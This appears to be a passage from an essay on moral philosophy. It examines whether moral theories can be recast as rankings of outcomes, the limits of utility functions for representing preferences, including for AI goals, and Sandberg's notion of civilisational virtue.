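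| | Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Number of broken promises | 2 | 1 |
| Abe's ranking | Better | Worse |
| Bert's ranking | Worse | Better |

The method works for almost any moral theory, because we can rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. But we could also turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by saying that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most happiness. So a ranking that matches a theory's verdicts doesn't show that acts are right because of their outcomes. If someone thinks lying is wrong because God forbids it, we can give a lower rank to histories in which they tell lies, but the ranking leaves out their reason.

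Absolute duties are also hard to represent with a single number. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes how to rewrite an absolute ban on lying, roughly by having each person treat her own lies as infinitely bad. But then any chance of lying is infinitely bad too, so she should refuse a job that carries a one-in-a-billion chance of her ever lying, however much good she could do there. If her lies are only finitely bad, a large enough benefit justifies one, and the ban is no longer absolute.

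### Where the rewriting fails

Some people suspect that every moral theory is consequentialist in disguise. Brown proves that this is false if consequentialism means that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, and that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. A theory fits this description if and only if it meets three conditions:

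- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same possible outcomes, the same choices are right for both.
- No moral dilemmas: every choice includes at least one right option.
- Dominance: if *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one choice, then *y* is wrong in every choice that includes *x*.

It is easy to see that a single ranking guarantees all three. To prove the converse, Brown builds a ranking out of the theory's verdicts on pairs, so that *y* is at least as good as *x* if *y* is right when they are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, this ranking is complete. The harder step is to show that it is transitive:

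1. Suppose it isn't. Then for some *x*, *y* and *z*, *y* is at least as good as *x* and *z* is at least as good as *y*, but *z* is not at least as good as *x*.
2. So *z* is wrong when the only alternative is *x*. By dominance, *z* is also wrong when all three are available.
3. If *y* were right among the three, dominance would make *z* wrong in a choice between *y* and *z*. But *z* is right there, so *y* is wrong among the three.
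4. By the same reasoning, *x* is wrong among the three.
5. All three options are then wrong, which is a moral dilemma, and the theory doesn't allow any.

Several familiar views break at least one of the conditions. Nozick held that rights limit what each person may do, so nobody may kill one innocent person even to stop someone else killing two. This violates agent neutrality, as Abe's promise does. We could reply that everyone has the same goal, "respect rights yourself", just as all the runners in a race have the goal of winning. Brown answers that this doesn't give us a single ranking. What anyone should do never depends on how Abe's situation in one history compares with Bert's in another, so many different ways of making those comparisons would fit the theory equally well.

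If rights can conflict, a theory on which violating a right is always wrong creates dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. The philosopher James Dreier replies that such theories are implausible anyway. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible, but thinks ruling them out is a substantive claim.

Dominance excludes views that ask only for a good enough result. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as the best available option. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the threshold falls to 80 and both are right. No single ranking of outcomes can give both verdicts, because the first requires the outcome worth 100 to be better than the one worth 80, and the second requires them to be equally good.

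Views that let people sacrifice themselves have the same problem. Suppose Ana and Ben have equally bad headaches, and Ana can cure both, only Ben's, or only her own. On Theodore Sider's theory, an act is right if it is best for everyone or best for everyone except the agent. Ana may then cure both headaches or only Ben's, but not only her own. If she can't cure both, she may cure either one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts this theory as consequentialist because it allows two rankings at once, but a formula of purpose gives only one ranking.

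Brown regards these limits as good news for consequentialists, because a theory that fitted every moral view would have no content. The limits don't rule out a formula of purpose either, since it needn't determine which acts are right. But then the formula wouldn't settle what people may do to bring about the best history, so a civilisation would also need rules about rights.

### What preferences leave out

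Someone could try to avoid these problems by using a function that represents people's preferences, whatever the reasons for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise using such a function to decide what AI systems should aim for, but much of their argument applies to any formula meant to define a purpose.

Their simplest point is that people's preferences have gaps, as experiments confirm, so a utility function can at most approximate them. It is also far too easy to find a function that fits what someone does. If a woman buys ten apples and then two oranges, we could suppose that she likes apples more, or we could give a value of 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. Both functions fit her behaviour, but the second is useless for predicting what she will do next.

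Adding structure to a function makes it easier to work with, but may leave out something a person values. Researchers who train AI systems often assume that the value of a whole sequence is the sum of the values of its moments. This assumption makes it hard to represent the value of keeping a promise. Handing a friend £20 on Friday has special importance if you borrowed it on Monday, but Friday itself looks the same whether or not you did. The sum can reflect the difference only if the description of Friday includes the loan. Ord's curve has a similar difficulty, because every bit of value must be assigned to a date.

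Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that calling an option "preferred" ranks it above another without giving the reason. Words like "beautiful", "honest" and "helpful" both describe and evaluate, and people use them to work out what they prefer. To judge whether someone was helpful, for instance, we have to know what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the help made a difference. It is hard to know how a preference extends to a new case without knowing the reasons behind it. Someone may prefer one novel to another because it is funnier, but a machine given only that ranking could write more novels of the same length that aren't funny.

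One proposal is to model decisions in three stages. A person first judges the options by each of her values separately. She then weighs the values against one another where she can, leaving some options unranked where she can't, and finally chooses. The model is meant to describe how people decide, so it doesn't establish how they should weigh honesty against kindness. But it records where the trade-offs came from, which a single utility function does not.

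### A virtuous civilisation

A person with good character doesn't usually try to maximise anything, and perhaps a civilisation doesn't need to either. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Anders Sandberg (2025) develops Ord's suggestion that humanity as a whole can have virtues and vices. He tentatively defines a civilisational virtue as an acquired civilisational trait that produces good outcomes or is good in itself.

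A civilisation can have the trait even if its members don't. Individual scientists can be biased and stubborn, yet science corrects many of their mistakes through institutions that check results. Similarly, no individual can cause or prevent most extinctions, but a society can take good or bad care of other species. Whether a group's good behaviour counts as virtue may depend on how it comes about. A market can make people richer even though none of the traders is trying to. On the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account, that isn't a virtue, because the traders have no joint commitment to the result.

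One objection is that history follows general laws, whatever individuals intend, so a civilisation deserves no more praise than a gas does for its pressure. Sandberg replies with Popper's argument that nobody can predict new ideas, and adds that small events can change the whole system. For example, a particular group of people at Bretton Woods in 1944 set up institutions that shaped the world economy for decades. He concedes that humanity currently has little control over its course, because no institution can reliably make states act together, but he thinks humanity may be slowly gaining more.

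Sandberg's candidate virtues include truthfulness, caution, patience, peace, and care in the use of technology. Peace shows most clearly how this approach differs from maximising. A world may have no wars because a totalitarian state controls it, because everyone fears nuclear retaliation, or because people settle their disputes without violence. He thinks only the last is properly peaceful, although the number of wars is zero in all three. Someone could build this difference into a ranking, as with broken promises, but would first have to recognise it.

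The virtues can also conflict. A patient civilisation might leave its coal in the ground for later generations, which could make people alive today poorer. Sandberg doesn't offer a rate for trading one virtue against another. Discussing how to prioritise risks to humanity's survival, he sees little hope for a convenient decision rule and says people have to weigh different kinds of evidence and cooperate despite disagreeing. He compares this to practical wisdom, the skill of judging well in particular cases. This probably describes how sensible people make such decisions, but it gives them little help when they disagree about whether to mine the coal.

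On Aristotle's view, virtues also require an end, since a trait is excellent only in relation to a good life for that kind of being. Sandberg accepts that civilisational virtues need an end too, and considers two possibilities. The first is the sum of the good within the civilisation, such as its inhabitants' wellbeing. The virtues would then guide a civilisation towards what the total view already ranks highest, and all the objections to that view would return. The second is doing well at a practice that civilisations have of their own, which is to hold together, reason and act over long periods. But an empire that runs on slavery may hold together for centuries, and to deny that it is an excellent civilisation, we have to judge the purpose for which it holds together.
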